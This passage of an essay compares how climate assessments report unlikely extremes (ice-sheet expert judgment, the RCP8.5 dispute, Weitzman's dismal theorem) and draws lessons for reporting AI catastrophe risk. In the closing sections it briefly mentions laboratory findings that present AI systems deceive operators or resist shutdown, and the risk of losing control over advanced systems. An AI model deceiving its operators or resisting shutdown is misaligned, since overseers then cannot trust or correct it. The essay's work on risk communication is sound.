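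The likelihood terms are also too broad at low probabilities, where precision matters most. "Extremely unlikely" means anything from 0 to 5%, so it covers both a 5% and a 0.01% chance of the same catastrophe, even though expected deaths are 500 times higher at 5%.

Under the guidance, authors give probabilities only where the evidence supports them. This rule is sensible for each finding, but it can distort a total, because the dangers scientists understand least are the most likely to be left out. In an invented example, well-understood processes will raise the sea by 30 to 60 cm, and most specialists see a 10% chance that a poorly understood one will add another metre. Authors who include only what they can model will publish a range of 30 to 60 cm, which in effect treats the chance of the extra metre as zero, although no specialist thinks it is.

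### The 2007 projections

Ice sheets raise sea levels when their surface melts and when their glaciers flow into the ocean. Flow is harder to model than surface melting, partly because floating ice shelves hold back many glaciers, which can speed up when a shelf breaks apart. In parts of Antarctica the ice also rests on ground that lies below sea level and slopes down inland. As the edge of the ice retreats, it reaches thicker ice, which flows out faster and causes more retreat.

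The 2007 report projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, across all its emissions scenarios. The summary stated that this range excluded future rapid changes in ice flow. It estimated that another 10 to 20 cm was possible if ice flow increased in proportion to warming, and it gave no upper limit. But the 2001 report's range had reached 88 cm, so a reader who compared the two ranges might have thought the danger had shrunk.

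Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, objected that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus draws attention to expected outcomes, whose numbers then become anchored in policymakers' minds. They thought the basic science had become credible enough that governments needed consensus less than they needed a full account of the uncertainty, including extremes that a consensus might leave out. Michael Oppenheimer had himself been a lead author of several IPCC reports, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process*.

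Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* applies the same criticism to emissions scenarios. Researchers had come to measure the uncertainty in future warming and sea level using a few "marker" scenarios chosen to represent the published literature. Such scenarios may not cover everything that could happen, just as the centre of a cluster doesn't show how far the cluster extends.

A reply in the same journal, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), called several of these statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the panel to understate the risk. The panel printed the exclusion beside the numbers, which is a good defence. It also had no reliable model of rapid ice flow, which would explain the omission without any pressure to agree. The range was still too narrow for anyone who took it to cover the whole risk, and people can easily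 quote a number without its caveat.

The climate scientist James Hansen suspected a social cause for such omissions. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer had suggested that global warming could break up the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen (2007) remembers that colleagues who called Mercer's paper alarmist were treated as more authoritative, and believes that scientists who preached caution did better at winning research funds. This is one scientist's recollection, but the incentive he describes could make authors wary of reporting tails even when nobody asks them to omit them.

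### Asking ice-sheet experts

If models can't represent a process, researchers can ask specialists for probabilities. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, did this with 22 experts at two-day workshops. The experts considered snowfall, meltwater runoff and the flow of ice into the sea. They gave a median and a 90% range for each process in Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica at four dates, under warming of 2°C and of 5°C by 2100.

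As in the 49 studies that Cooke analysed, the team tested the experts on questions with known answers, 16 in this case, and weighted each expert by the results. If an expert's ranges are accurate, about 5% of the true answers should fall below them, 45% between the lower bound and the median, 45% between the median and the upper bound, and 5% above them. The *statistical accuracy* score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate from this pattern at least as much by chance. The test is severe. A hypothetical expert whose ranges contain 14 of the 16 answers, with one miss on each side, would score about 0.99, while one whose ranges contain only eight, with four misses on each side, would score about 0.001.

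The team also scored *informativeness*, which is higher for narrower ranges. Each expert's weight was then proportional to

statistical accuracy × informativeness,

unless the accuracy score was 0.01 or lower, in which case the weight was zero. Accuracy scores varied by a factor of millions and informativeness by a factor of about three, so accuracy mattered far more. Only eight experts, six from the Washington workshop and two from the London one, received any weight. A stricter cutoff would have given the pool a slightly better score but left only two people in it, and the team wanted both workshops represented.

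| Rise by 2100 compared with 2000 | Median | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice sheets alone, 2°C | 26 cm | 12–53 cm | 3–81 cm |
| Ice sheets alone, 5°C | 51 cm | 22–112 cm | 7–178 cm |
| All causes, 2°C | 69 cm | 49–98 cm | 36–126 cm |
| All causes, 5°C | 111 cm | 79–174 cm | 62–238 cm |

The upper tail is long even by 2100 and grows quickly afterwards. For 2200 with 5°C of warming, the experts' median estimate of sea-level rise from the ice sheets is 1.3 metres and their 83rd percentile is 2.5 metres, but their 95th percentile is 7.5 metres. A report that gives only the likely range would stop at the 83rd percentile and leave out the next 5 metres. Bamber and colleagues criticise the IPCC's 2013 report for this, and say that looking only at the likely range will probably lead to a poor evaluation of the true risks.

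The experts also expected the extreme cases to have a different main cause from the ordinary ones. They estimated that, with 5°C of warming by 2100, Greenland would contribute on average about half of the ice sheets' total contribution to sea level rise. In the worst tenth of cases, its share falls to 30%, and Antarctica supplies most of the rest through processes that barely matter in milder futures. Scaling up the numbers in a median scenario would therefore give the wrong main cause for an extreme one. The same could be true of AI, where the events that lead to a catastrophe may hardly appear in a scenario about moderate disruption.

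The chance that all three ice sheets would exceed their 95th percentiles would be 1 in 8,000 (0.05³) if they were independent, but 1 in 20 if they always moved together. The team asked the experts how closely extreme losses would go together, and including their answers raised the 95th percentile for 2300 from 8.2 to 9.7 metres. Froolow's model of AI risk had a similar problem because it shuffled people's answers as if the steps were unrelated. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* uses the ice-sheet study to show that ignoring such links can make extremes look less probable than they are.

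The weighting is a strength of these estimates, because the tail remained after the team removed the experts who did badly on the test questions. But those questions concern things scientists have already measured, and skill at answering them may not extend to predicting an ice sheet collapse of a kind nobody has seen. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* points out that the conditions for good expert judgment are hard to meet when the process is poorly understood. The choice of weights can also be controversial. After an earlier round of the study, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) defended their methods in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* against two researchers who proposed a different way of combining the answers.

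Expert opinion also changes. The ice experts were more uncertain in 2018 than a similar group had been in 2012, although models and observations had improved. Bamber and colleagues link this partly to new research on *marine ice cliff instability*, in which tall cliffs of ice at the edge of an ice sheet collapse under their own weight. If that mechanism proves weaker than feared in 2018, part of the tail may shrink. Resources' *Iceman cometh* gives the 90% range for 2300 as a 9 cm fall in sea level to a 9.7 metre rise, from ice sheets alone.

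### A separate line for the high end

The IPCC's 2021 report kept its usual likely range for sea-level rise and added projections that included poorly understood ice-sheet processes. Under very high emissions, the likely range for 2100 was 63 to 101 cm, based only on processes understood with at least medium confidence. With the poorly understood processes included, the report stated, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 "cannot be ruled out".

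| Projection for about 2100, high emissions | Rise | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2007 | 26–59 cm | Excludes rapid changes in ice flow |
| IPCC, 2013 | 52–98 cm | Likely range |
| Bamber and colleagues, 2019 | 79–174 cm | Experts' 66% range for 5°C |
| Bamber and colleagues, 2019 | 62–238 cm | Experts' 90% range for 5°C |
| IPCC, 2021, main projection | 63–101 cm | Likely range, processes with at least medium confidence |
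| IPCC, 2021, high-end case | Approaching 2 m | Includes low-confidence processes, no probability |

The rows use slightly different starting dates and emissions, so small differences between them mean little. The high-end figures, however, are well above the likely ranges. Someone who saw only the panel's likely ranges from 2013 and 2021 would think little had changed, but by 2021 the panel was also warning of a rise about twice as large.

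According to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, the 2021 report put high-end sea-level projections in its main figures and tables, and in its summary for policymakers, so that readers wouldn't neglect them. It also described the processes that could cause such a rise, including the early break-up of ice shelves and faster ice loss from Greenland, so coastal planners can watch for warning signs. For each level of rise, the report estimated the range of years in which it might occur. An engineer whose flood barrier would fail at one metre of rise can use this to see how soon it might need replacing.

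The high-end case has no probability attached. A city comparing the cost of a higher barrier with the damage it would prevent needs a probability, or at least a range of them, and "cannot be ruled out" could mean 10% or one in a million. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* describes an argument for withholding the probability because the experts' knowledge fits too many different distributions. Bamber and colleagues publish percentiles instead. Publishing them with a clear warning about their weakness seems better to us than giving no probability, because a city deciding on a barrier will use some probability anyway, and the engineers are unlikely to guess better than the ice specialists.

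### Systematic bias or selected cases?

In 2013 the historians of science Keynyn Brysse and Naomi Oreskes, with colleagues including Oppenheimer, used the phrase "erring on the side of least drama" for a suspected tendency among climate scientists to understate the effects of warming. They reviewed comparisons of climate projections with later observations and concluded that IPCC assessments had underpredicted at least some key effects and had overpredicted less often. They suggested that scientists value restraint and moderation, and so feel safer with a dull estimate than with an alarming one. An opinion piece republished by Common Dreams (2019) similarly claims that new data on ice extent, sea level and ocean temperature had generally turned out worse than the earlier prevailing view. It argues that consistent underestimation is a form of bias, whatever the motive.

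These comparisons show which way the errors tend to run, but they aren't a random sample. Brysse and her colleagues examined cases that seemed likely to be informative, such as the West Antarctic ice sheet and the loss of ozone over the Arctic. A stronger test would list all of the panel's projections for a given year before anyone knew which had failed, then count the errors in both directions. The evidence is also not fully independent, because Oppenheimer helped write the 2007 objection, the least-drama paper and the 2019 ice-sheet study. And a report can underpredict a trend without leaving out a tail. Arctic sea ice, for example, could shrink faster than the median projection and still be well inside the published range.

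The physicist Robert Socolow found a more relevant case, because it includes a record of what the authors believed before they wrote the summary. It concerns *equilibrium climate sensitivity*, the long-run warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The 2007 report called a range of 2.0°C to 4.5°C "likely", which it defined as a 66% probability. Splitting the remainder evenly gives a 17% chance of more than 4.5°C, but the report said only that such values "cannot be excluded".

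Socolow asked why. Martin Manning, who had helped to lead the work, explained that some authors thought values above 4.5°C very unlikely, while others thought nobody could determine the upper end. Socolow interpreted this as a disagreement between probabilities of roughly 5% and 17%. The agreed wording, "cannot be excluded", gave readers neither figure. Socolow said it sounded like the small print in a stock prospectus, even though 17% is the chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette.

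In 2011 he published a proposal that the next report say that some authors put the probability at 17% and others at 5%, and explain why. He wanted the panel to set out fully what scientists did and didn't understand about high-consequence outcomes. He also suggested describing two worlds with the same amount of greenhouse gas in the air, one where humanity had been lucky and one where it hadn't. This would show readers that current science allowed both, and make it harder for critics to accuse the panel of scaremongering.

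Later research did not fully vindicate the more worried researchers. The 2021 report narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4.0°C and gave 2–5°C as very likely, meaning a probability of at least 90%. If we again split the remaining probability evenly above and below each range, the chance of exceeding 4.5°C is between about 5% and 17%, the two figures in the old dispute. The 2007 wording hid a serious possibility, but printing only the higher figure would probably have overstated it, so printing both would have served readers best.

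In 2021, Florian Jehn and his colleagues counted how often IPCC reports mentioned different levels of warming and compared the counts with how probable each level was. The reports mentioned 1.5°C and 2°C much more often than expected from their probabilities, and 3°C or more much less often. A second study in 2022 found that the focus of successive assessment reports had shifted towards lower temperatures.

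These counts cover whole reports, so they avoid hand-picked examples. But they measure attention, and a report can mention 2°C a hundred times without calling it likely. Governments adopted 1.5°C and 2°C as goals in the 2015 Paris Agreement, so they naturally wanted to know what those worlds would be like. Neglect can still reinforce itself. If few researchers study a world that is 4°C warmer, the panel will have little evidence about it for the next assessment, and under its rules it can then say less.

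The evidence makes it fairly likely that the panel has leaned towards milder outcomes on poorly understood physical processes. It doesn't show that climate assessments in general suppress their tails. Other parts of the literature may have erred the other way, for instance by relying heavily on the very high emissions pathway RCP8.5.

### A name and a chapter for unlikely disasters

The panel's sixth assessment, which includes the 2021 report, used the category *low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes* for outcomes whose probability is low or not well known but which could do great harm to society and ecosystems. The category makes it possible to include dangers that a likely range would leave out.

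Climate assessments describe many low-likelihood dangers through *storylines*, which are physically consistent accounts of how an outcome could unfold, with no probability attached. The 2021 report used them for a climate sensitivity above the very likely range and for rapid loss of polar ice. Unlike the stories in a typical AI scenario set, each storyline is built backwards from the extreme outcome to the events that would have to cause it. A storyline can still make an outcome seem more probable than it is, because it contains the same kind of causal detail that misled Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters.

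The seventh assessment will be the panel's first to devote a chapter to abrupt changes, low-likelihood high-impact events and tipping points. Earlier reports covered these subjects, but the sixth spread them across many chapters. Several countries had asked for a special report on tipping points.

In November 2025 the IPCC and the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which coordinates international climate research, held a three-day workshop in Paris for authors of the new chapter and other specialists. *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (WCRP and IPCC, 2026) records their proposals, which the IPCC has not endorsed.

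The participants objected to "low-likelihood" mainly because it suggests the panel has assessed the probability and found it to be low, when usually nobody knows the probability. They proposed the term "High Impact Potential" for events whose probability is not well known but whose effects would be severe on a large scale, though they debated whether "possible" or "plausible" would be better than "potential".

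The new name corrects a misunderstanding, but its definition may leave out some outcomes that the old one included. The old definition covered probabilities that were "low or not well known", while the new one covers only those that are not well known. Read literally, it would exclude a disaster that scientists confidently put at 1%. Summaries can already easily drop such unlikely outcomes, even when scientists agree on the probability. The chapter title that governments agreed on still contains the old term, so readers may see both.

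The existing definition of a "tipping point" is a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. Participants found this vague and noted that some systems have several thresholds. They preferred to define a tipping *system* as a part of the Earth system whose changes reinforce themselves once it crosses a threshold and are either abrupt or irreversible on human timescales. They didn't decide what counts as a human timescale or whether "element" would be a better word than "system". Any count of how often assessments mention tipping points depends on what qualifies as one.

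Participants also disagreed about whether talking about tipping points helps at all. When a moderator asked if it distracts people and encourages fatalism, most held up yellow cards to show that they partly agreed. Speakers from several regions reported that officials found the idea too abstract to use, while cyclones, floods and heatwaves got plenty of attention. In *Reflecting on the science of climate tipping points*, Stocker, Jones and colleagues (2025) also see a widening gap between how scientists and the public perceive the subject.

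The workshop advised communicators to avoid "abstract, catastrophic, doomsday scenarios" and talk about specific issues that seem more manageable. This may well keep an audience listening, and the participants also wanted to be honest about the risks. But the advice works against the purpose of the new chapter. An author who follows it too closely could again err on the side of least drama, describing the flooding of one harbour without ever mentioning that the whole ice sheet might collapse.

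The participants agreed that averages are a poor guide to tipping, because tipping may happen in only one simulation or one model. In an invented example, 50 simulations start with an ocean current at a strength of 15 units. It weakens to 12 in 49 of them and collapses to 2 in the other. The average is 11.8, which looks like ordinary weakening. The workshop therefore recommended that authors also examine individual simulations and contrast a world in which a tipping system has crossed its threshold with one in which it hasn't, an approach similar to Socolow's lucky and unlucky worlds.

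### What carries over to AI

AI reports could repeat the mistake of the IPCC's 2007 report, which left rapid changes in ice flow out of its sea-level projections. If an AI report describes only developments for which there is good evidence, it will probably include job losses and leave out a loss of control over advanced systems, for which the evidence is thinner and more disputed. Readers may then take the omission as a judgment that the risk is negligible. It would help to distinguish confidence from likelihood, since an expert can have very little confidence in any estimate of the risk and still think it could easily be 10%. It would also help to follow Socolow's approach of printing both sides' numbers when authors can't agree.

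Climate scientists have better ways to limit their tails. Melting all the ice in Greenland and Antarctica would raise the sea by about 65 metres, and physics limits how quickly that ice can melt or flow, so a glaciologist can reject a storyline in which Antarctica melts in ten years. Evidence from the distant past also shows that ice sheets have collapsed before, and that the Atlantic current that carries warm water north shut down during ice ages. These checks are far from complete. Satellites have measured the ice sheets only since the 1990s, current models of the whole Earth system don't represent how ice sheets interact with ocean circulation, and no past period warmed as people are warming the planet now.

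AI forecasters have no record of past transitions and no accepted equation for how a more capable system will behave. Researchers can show in laboratory tests that a present system deceives its operators or resists shutdown, but they have to guess how far such results apply to a much more capable one. People also change the risk in response to forecasts, by adding safeguards or by racing one another. The ice experts' judgements were weighted by how well they answered 16 questions with known answers, but the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament suggest that a similar test would do little to settle the argument over AI.

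Applying the label "high impact, probability unknown" to AI is therefore riskier than it looks. In climate science, the label covers only outcomes that are physically possible, but almost any AI disaster that someone can describe would meet the definition. A report that listed them all would give readers no way to tell a serious danger from a far-fetched one.

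## Climate disputes over giving extremes too much weight

Climate research also supplies the best evidence that a small scenario set can make an extreme seem too likely. From 2011, climate scientists worked mainly with four pathways for greenhouse gases. The developers of the highest one, RCP8.5, meant it as a worst case. But many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual", the future to expect if governments did nothing about the climate, and took it for the most likely outcome.

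### How a worst case became "business as usual"

RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway". The 8.5 is the *radiative forcing* in 2100, which is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the planet compared with pre-industrial times. To reach that level, the modellers assumed fast population growth, slow income growth and only modest gains in energy efficiency. In the scenario, yearly carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100, coal use rises fivefold, and people turn coal into car fuel when oil runs short.

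This seemed less strange at the time, because global emissions had grown by 30% in the previous decade and clean energy was expensive, as Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) recall in *On the death of RCP8.5*. Even then, RCP8.5 was at about the 90th percentile of the available scenarios without climate policy. Sarofim, Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* that this rank isn't a probability, because nobody had designed those scenarios to be equally likely. If several modelling teams had each added another coal-heavy run, RCP8.5 would have ranked lower without any change in the world.

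Hausfather and colleagues blame the label partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenario and the climate scientists who used it. The choice of four pathways probably contributed. Only RCP8.5 represented a world without climate policy, so it was the obvious choice for comparing action with inaction, even though it was an extreme version of inaction. More ordinary scenarios without climate policy had been published, with emissions as low as those of RCP4.5, the second-lowest pathway, but the set included none of them.

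Scientists also liked RCP8.5 because strong warming stands out more clearly from natural variation, which makes its effects easier to measure in a simulation. That is a good reason to run the scenario often, but it isn't evidence that the scenario is likely.

### The critique and the replies

In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. In *Emissions* (2020), Hausfather and Peters urged researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. They feared that exaggeration would make the problem look unsolvable and lead to poor planning. By then coal use had levelled off, and Hausfather and Ritchie had argued that "business as usual" meant about 3°C of warming by 2100, not 4 or 5°C.

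Some climate scientists were unimpressed. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, complained that a newspaper opinion piece dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts relied heavily on an earlier article by Hausfather with a similar argument. Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but thought the change "just not very substantive". He suggested judging such criticisms by how much of the literature scientists would have to rewrite.

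By that test, the answer depends on the study. A physicist who uses RCP8.5 to see how rainfall responds to strong warming has to change only a sentence or two, but an economist who reports the difference between RCP8.5 and a milder future as the benefit of climate policy has to change the result. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that RCP8.5 leads to about 1.7°C more warming by 2100 than today's policies would. They attribute only around 0.7°C of that gap to real progress, and the remaining degree comes from starting with a future that was never likely.

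### Carbon-cycle surprises and other reasons to keep it

The argument about coal leaves out part of the risk. Most climate models used RCP8.5's greenhouse gas concentrations, not its emissions, and concentrations could reach the same level with less coal burning if land and oceans absorb less carbon dioxide than expected.

Sarofim and colleagues ran 10,000 possible emissions paths, based on experts' forecasts of population, economic growth and emissions, through a simple climate model with 1,001 different settings. They estimated a 0.03% chance that emissions in 2100 would exceed those of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. The chance that radiative forcing would exceed 8.5 watts per square metre was 0.53%, about 18 times as high.

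An extra source of uncertainty often makes extreme outcomes much more likely, and time has an even larger effect. With a bell curve, for example, widening the spread by a third raises a 0.03% chance to about 0.5%.

| Radiative forcing | Chance of exceeding it in 2100 | In 2150 | In 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 watts per square metre | 7.2% | 22% | 32% |
| 8.5 watts per square metre | 0.53% | 6.9% | 20% |

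Sarofim and colleagues chose 1% as the probability above which a high-end scenario matters for policy, while accepting that others might choose a different threshold. The probability of forcing reaching 8.5 W/m² is below 1% in 2100 but well above it by 2150. Since most simulations stopped in 2100, researchers could use the end of an RCP8.5 run to represent the next century's climate.

A very hot scenario is also useful for estimating how damage grows with each degree, because some methods don't work above the hottest simulated temperature. RCP8.5 is still not a sensible forecast for 2100. The 0.53% figure is uncertain, since it comes from the far tail of expert judgments and a simplified model, but it would have to be about 100 times higher to justify calling RCP8.5 "business as usual".

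### What replaced it

Climate modelling groups run a common set of scenarios for each IPCC assessment. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, describe the seven scenarios for the next assessment. They call the emissions in SSP5-8.5 implausible, given climate policy, recent trends and cheaper renewable energy. In their new High scenario, governments abandon climate policies, countries stop cooperating and clean energy gets cheaper more slowly. They intend its emissions to be "as high as plausible" and say it is not a business-as-usual scenario.

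Hausfather (2026) reports in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that the High scenario has about half the total carbon dioxide emissions of SSP5-8.5 and leads to 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.7°C for SSP5-8.5. The highest scenarios of the three previous generations all reached between 4.6°C and 4.9°C.

The new design keeps the tail, but readers now have to look for it within each scenario and after 2100. Where possible, models will calculate concentrations from emissions, so a surprise in the carbon cycle will show up as a wider range of warming within each scenario. The models will also run to at least 2150. Hausfather estimates that by then the High scenario has about a 60% chance of passing 4°C and a 20% chance of passing 5°C. Even the Medium scenario, which continues the policies of 2025, has a 25% chance of passing 4°C by 2150, up from 3% in 2100. WCRP's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*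 also warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100. A summary that gives seven central estimates for 2100 would omit these risks.

The top of the range is still a matter of judgment. Van Vuuren and colleagues assume in their scenarios that climate change does no harm to economies or societies, so that researchers who add those impacts later don't count them twice. They acknowledge that this assumption matters most in the High scenario and that the real future may fall outside their range.

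The old label has also caused political problems. In May 2026 President Trump claimed that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!". Scientists had retired a worst-case scenario, but years of treating it as the expected outcome made it easier to present its retirement as a failure of the forecast.

### The dispute over probabilities

A clear statement of probability might have prevented the confusion, and climate scientists had argued since 2001 about whether to give one. The IPCC had just projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100 without saying which part of the range was more likely. The top of its previous range had been 3.5°C. IPCC (2007) recounts that the new range became controversial. Schneider was among those who warned that users would supply their own probabilities.

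Wigley and Raper (2001) gave 35 emissions scenarios equal probability because the scenarios came with none. Under that rule, the probability of a coal-heavy century depends on how many coal-heavy scenarios the modellers happened to write, which is another form of partition dependence.

Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, wanted scientists to study all potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. Both had worked on the scenarios, and they and their allies thought no method could give reliable probabilities for social and economic trends so far ahead. People also react to forecasts. If a warning about coal persuades governments to subsidise solar power, the warning helps to prevent the outcome it describes. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, regard such reactions as largely impossible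 to build into a prediction.

Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, proposed starting from the decision. Analysts look for a policy that does well in many futures, then work out how likely the futures in which it does badly would have to be before another policy became better. In an invented example, a flood barrier costs $1 billion and would prevent a $40 billion loss, so it is worth building if the chance of the flood is above 2.5%. Two experts who put that chance at 5% and 20% can therefore agree that the barrier is worth building.

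The history of RCP8.5 supports Schneider's prediction. Users who were given no probability supplied their own, and many of these were far too high. It is less clear that his remedy would have worked. People called RCP8.5 business as usual even though its position near the top of the published range was public, and they might have overlooked a probability in a technical paper just as easily.

Grubler and Nakicenovic were right about the difficulty. Anyone who read the 90th percentile as a 10% chance in 2011 would have used a figure hundreds of times higher than the 0.03% that Sarofim and colleagues later calculated for emissions. The 10% may still have been reasonable in 2011, since solar power might have stayed expensive and governments might have done less. But a probability published then and never revised would have misled readers by 2020.

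But their advice to study every outcome did not help readers interpret a set of four scenarios. According to the IPCC's account, Dessai and Hulme took a middle position, that people could still judge whether one group of similar futures is more likely than another. A prominent statement that RCP8.5 was less likely than milder futures without climate policy would have contradicted its "business as usual" label and would not have required a numerical probability.

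Van Vuuren and colleagues give no probabilities for their scenarios, because the available methods rest on judgments that many researchers don't share, but they expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between. However, EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) argues that policymakers need to know which scenarios are tail events and which are "a clear and present danger", and that investors can't price an asset without probabilities.

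### "Climate Endgame" and its critics

In 2022 Luke Kemp and ten colleagues argued in "Climate Endgame" that researchers had neglected the worst outcomes of climate change, including worldwide societal collapse and human extinction. Part of their evidence was a count by Jehn and colleagues of the temperatures mentioned in IPCC reports. "Climate Endgame" proposed research on mass extinctions and on how warming could cause mass death and illness, conflict or financial crises. It also called for scientists to combine the results, along with other global dangers, in an "integrated catastrophe assessment".

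Ordinary impact studies can easily miss such chains of events. For example, heat might ruin the harvest in two countries that export grain. Other exporters then ban sales abroad, prices rise, and the government of a country that depends on imported grain collapses. A study of how warming affects wheat yields would cover only the first step.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that catastrophic climate risks "should be neither understated nor overstated". They objected that much climate research already relied on implausibly high emissions. "Climate Endgame" did so itself in its map of extreme heat, which showed about two billion people living in very hot areas by around 2070. The map used a pathway called SSP3-7.0, which has about a third more total emissions from 2024 to 2100 than the new High scenario.

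Both sides can be right, because their main complaints concern different parts of the problem. Researchers can assume too much coal use and still study only the effects on crop yields, without asking whether hunger would lead to war. Correcting the emissions assumptions lowers the estimated chance of extreme warming, but it doesn't show how much warming a society can survive. Kemp and his colleagues replied that the risks were "neglected, plausible, and safe to study".

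### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Neither side could say exactly how much weight the worst outcomes deserve. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under certain assumptions, the worst outcomes outweigh everything else, a result he called the *dismal theorem*.

In an invented example, there is a 10% chance of a harm of 10, and smaller chances of harms of 100, 1,000 and so on. The harm of 10 adds 10% × 10 = 1 to the expected loss. How much the larger harms add depends on how quickly the probability falls each time the harm grows tenfold.

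| Each tenfold rise in harm divides the probability by | Added by levels 1, 2 and 3 | Total for ten levels | Total for eleven levels | Total without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10 | 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 11 | Infinite |
| 5 | 1, 2, 4 | 1,023 | 2,047 | Infinite |

In the first row, the extreme levels add little to the total. In the other two, every new level adds at least as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. A tail that thins this slowly is called *fat*.

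Weitzman's version also takes into account that losses hurt more as people become poorer. Suppose climate change reduces consumption from 1 to e^(−*y*), so that a larger *y* means a worse disaster. Economists often assume that an extra unit of consumption is then worth e^(*ηy*), where *η* (eta) measures aversion to risk. With *η* = 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to people who have lost 90% of their consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99%. If *f*(*y*) is the probability density of *y*, the expected value of one extra unit is

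the integral of e^(*ηy*) × *f*(*y*) over all *y*.

The integral is finite if *f* is a bell curve, because *f* eventually shrinks much faster than e^(*ηy*) grows. If *f* shrinks only like a power of *y*, such as 1/*y*⁴, then e^(*ηy*) eventually grows faster than *f* shrinks, and the integral is infinite. Taken literally, the infinite result means that people today should give up almost anything to provide one more guaranteed unit in the future.

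Weitzman expected a fat tail because scientists have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, and the true spread may be much larger than it looks. Under standard assumptions, someone who knows the spread of a bell curve puts the chance of a result more than five units above the centre at about 1 in 3.5 million. Someone who has to estimate the spread from four observations puts that chance at about 1 in 130, and moving from five units to ten makes it only seven times smaller.

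He didn't conclude that society should spend everything it has on the climate. Putting a very large but finite value on the survival of civilisation gives a finite result, but one that depends heavily on the value chosen. He warned that a cost-benefit analysis can look precise because it leaves out the part that matters most. He thought a handful of other dangers might be comparable, including pandemics, asteroids and runaway computer systems.

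### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, the economist behind one of the best-known models of climate policy, thought the theorem important but valid only under very limited conditions. He first objected to its assumption about human welfare, that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. This implies that society should pay any price to remove even the tiniest chance of losing everything. It would have to spend without limit to deflect an asteroid that almost certainly won't hit the Earth, and no society behaves that way.

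A second objection was that the total is infinite only if the tail is fat enough relative to people's aversion to risk, and there is little direct evidence about how fast the tail thins. Nordhaus also argued that people can learn and change course. When he tried extreme assumptions in his own model, catastrophe occurred only when the climate was very sensitive, the damage was very severe and people failed to act. Weitzman replied in 2011 that carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that people might learn the truth too late to change course.

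Nordhaus's objections make it hard to accept an infinite expected loss as a guide to policy, but the tail's shape still matters. A limit on the possible harm makes every total in the table finite, yet in the bottom row, raising that limit by one level doubles the total. The three rows would also be very hard to tell apart in practice. For a harm of 1,000, they give probabilities of 0.025%, 0.1% and 0.4%, and people's estimates of such small chances can differ by much more than that.

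So neither ignoring remote outcomes nor putting them first can be right in every case. A planner who leaves out everything beyond the third level omits an eighth of the expected loss in the top row and more than 99% of it in the bottom row. How much the tail should affect the decision depends on how fast it thins, and the tail is where there are fewest observations.

Forecasts of deaths from AI can't exceed the world's population, but the same problem remains below that limit. The AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a median probability of 12% to a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. If we treat this as one person's belief and assume a population of 8 billion, the expected deaths from such a catastrophe range from 96 million, if it kills only a tenth of people, to 960 million, if it kills everyone. The experts also put the chance that fewer than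 5,000 people survive at 3%, which raises the lower figure to 312 million. This second estimate narrows the range from tenfold to about threefold, provided the 3% is roughly right.

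## Ways to report AI risk that keep the tail, compared

The best way to report the risk of a rare catastrophe depends on how readers will use the report. Officials rehearsing an emergency need a scenario to plan for, while a finance ministry comparing the risks of AI and pandemics needs a probability. The table compares five formats.

| Format | What it keeps | Main cost | How it can mislead | Whom it suits |
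|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scenario set | Contrasting stories | The writers' time | Readers may take a missing catastrophe to be impossible | Planners who help to write the set |
| The same set plus a required catastrophe | The possibility of catastrophe, with a cause | One more story, and a dispute over which | Readers may think it as likely as the others | Departments that write emergency plans |
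| Weighted scenarios with conditional forecasts | The overall risk and how it varies with AI progress | Long surveys | The total looks more exact than it is | Finance ministries and national risk offices |
| Full distributions with the spread of opinion | The size of the tail and how many experts believe in it | Space, and readers' statistical skill | An average or a cut-off can still hide the extremes | Analysts and insurers |
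| Stress tests and robust decision methods | Extreme cases, without disputed probabilities | Testing every plan in every future | The choice of cases conceals a judgment of probability | Agencies that must act before experts agree |

### Adding a catastrophe to the set

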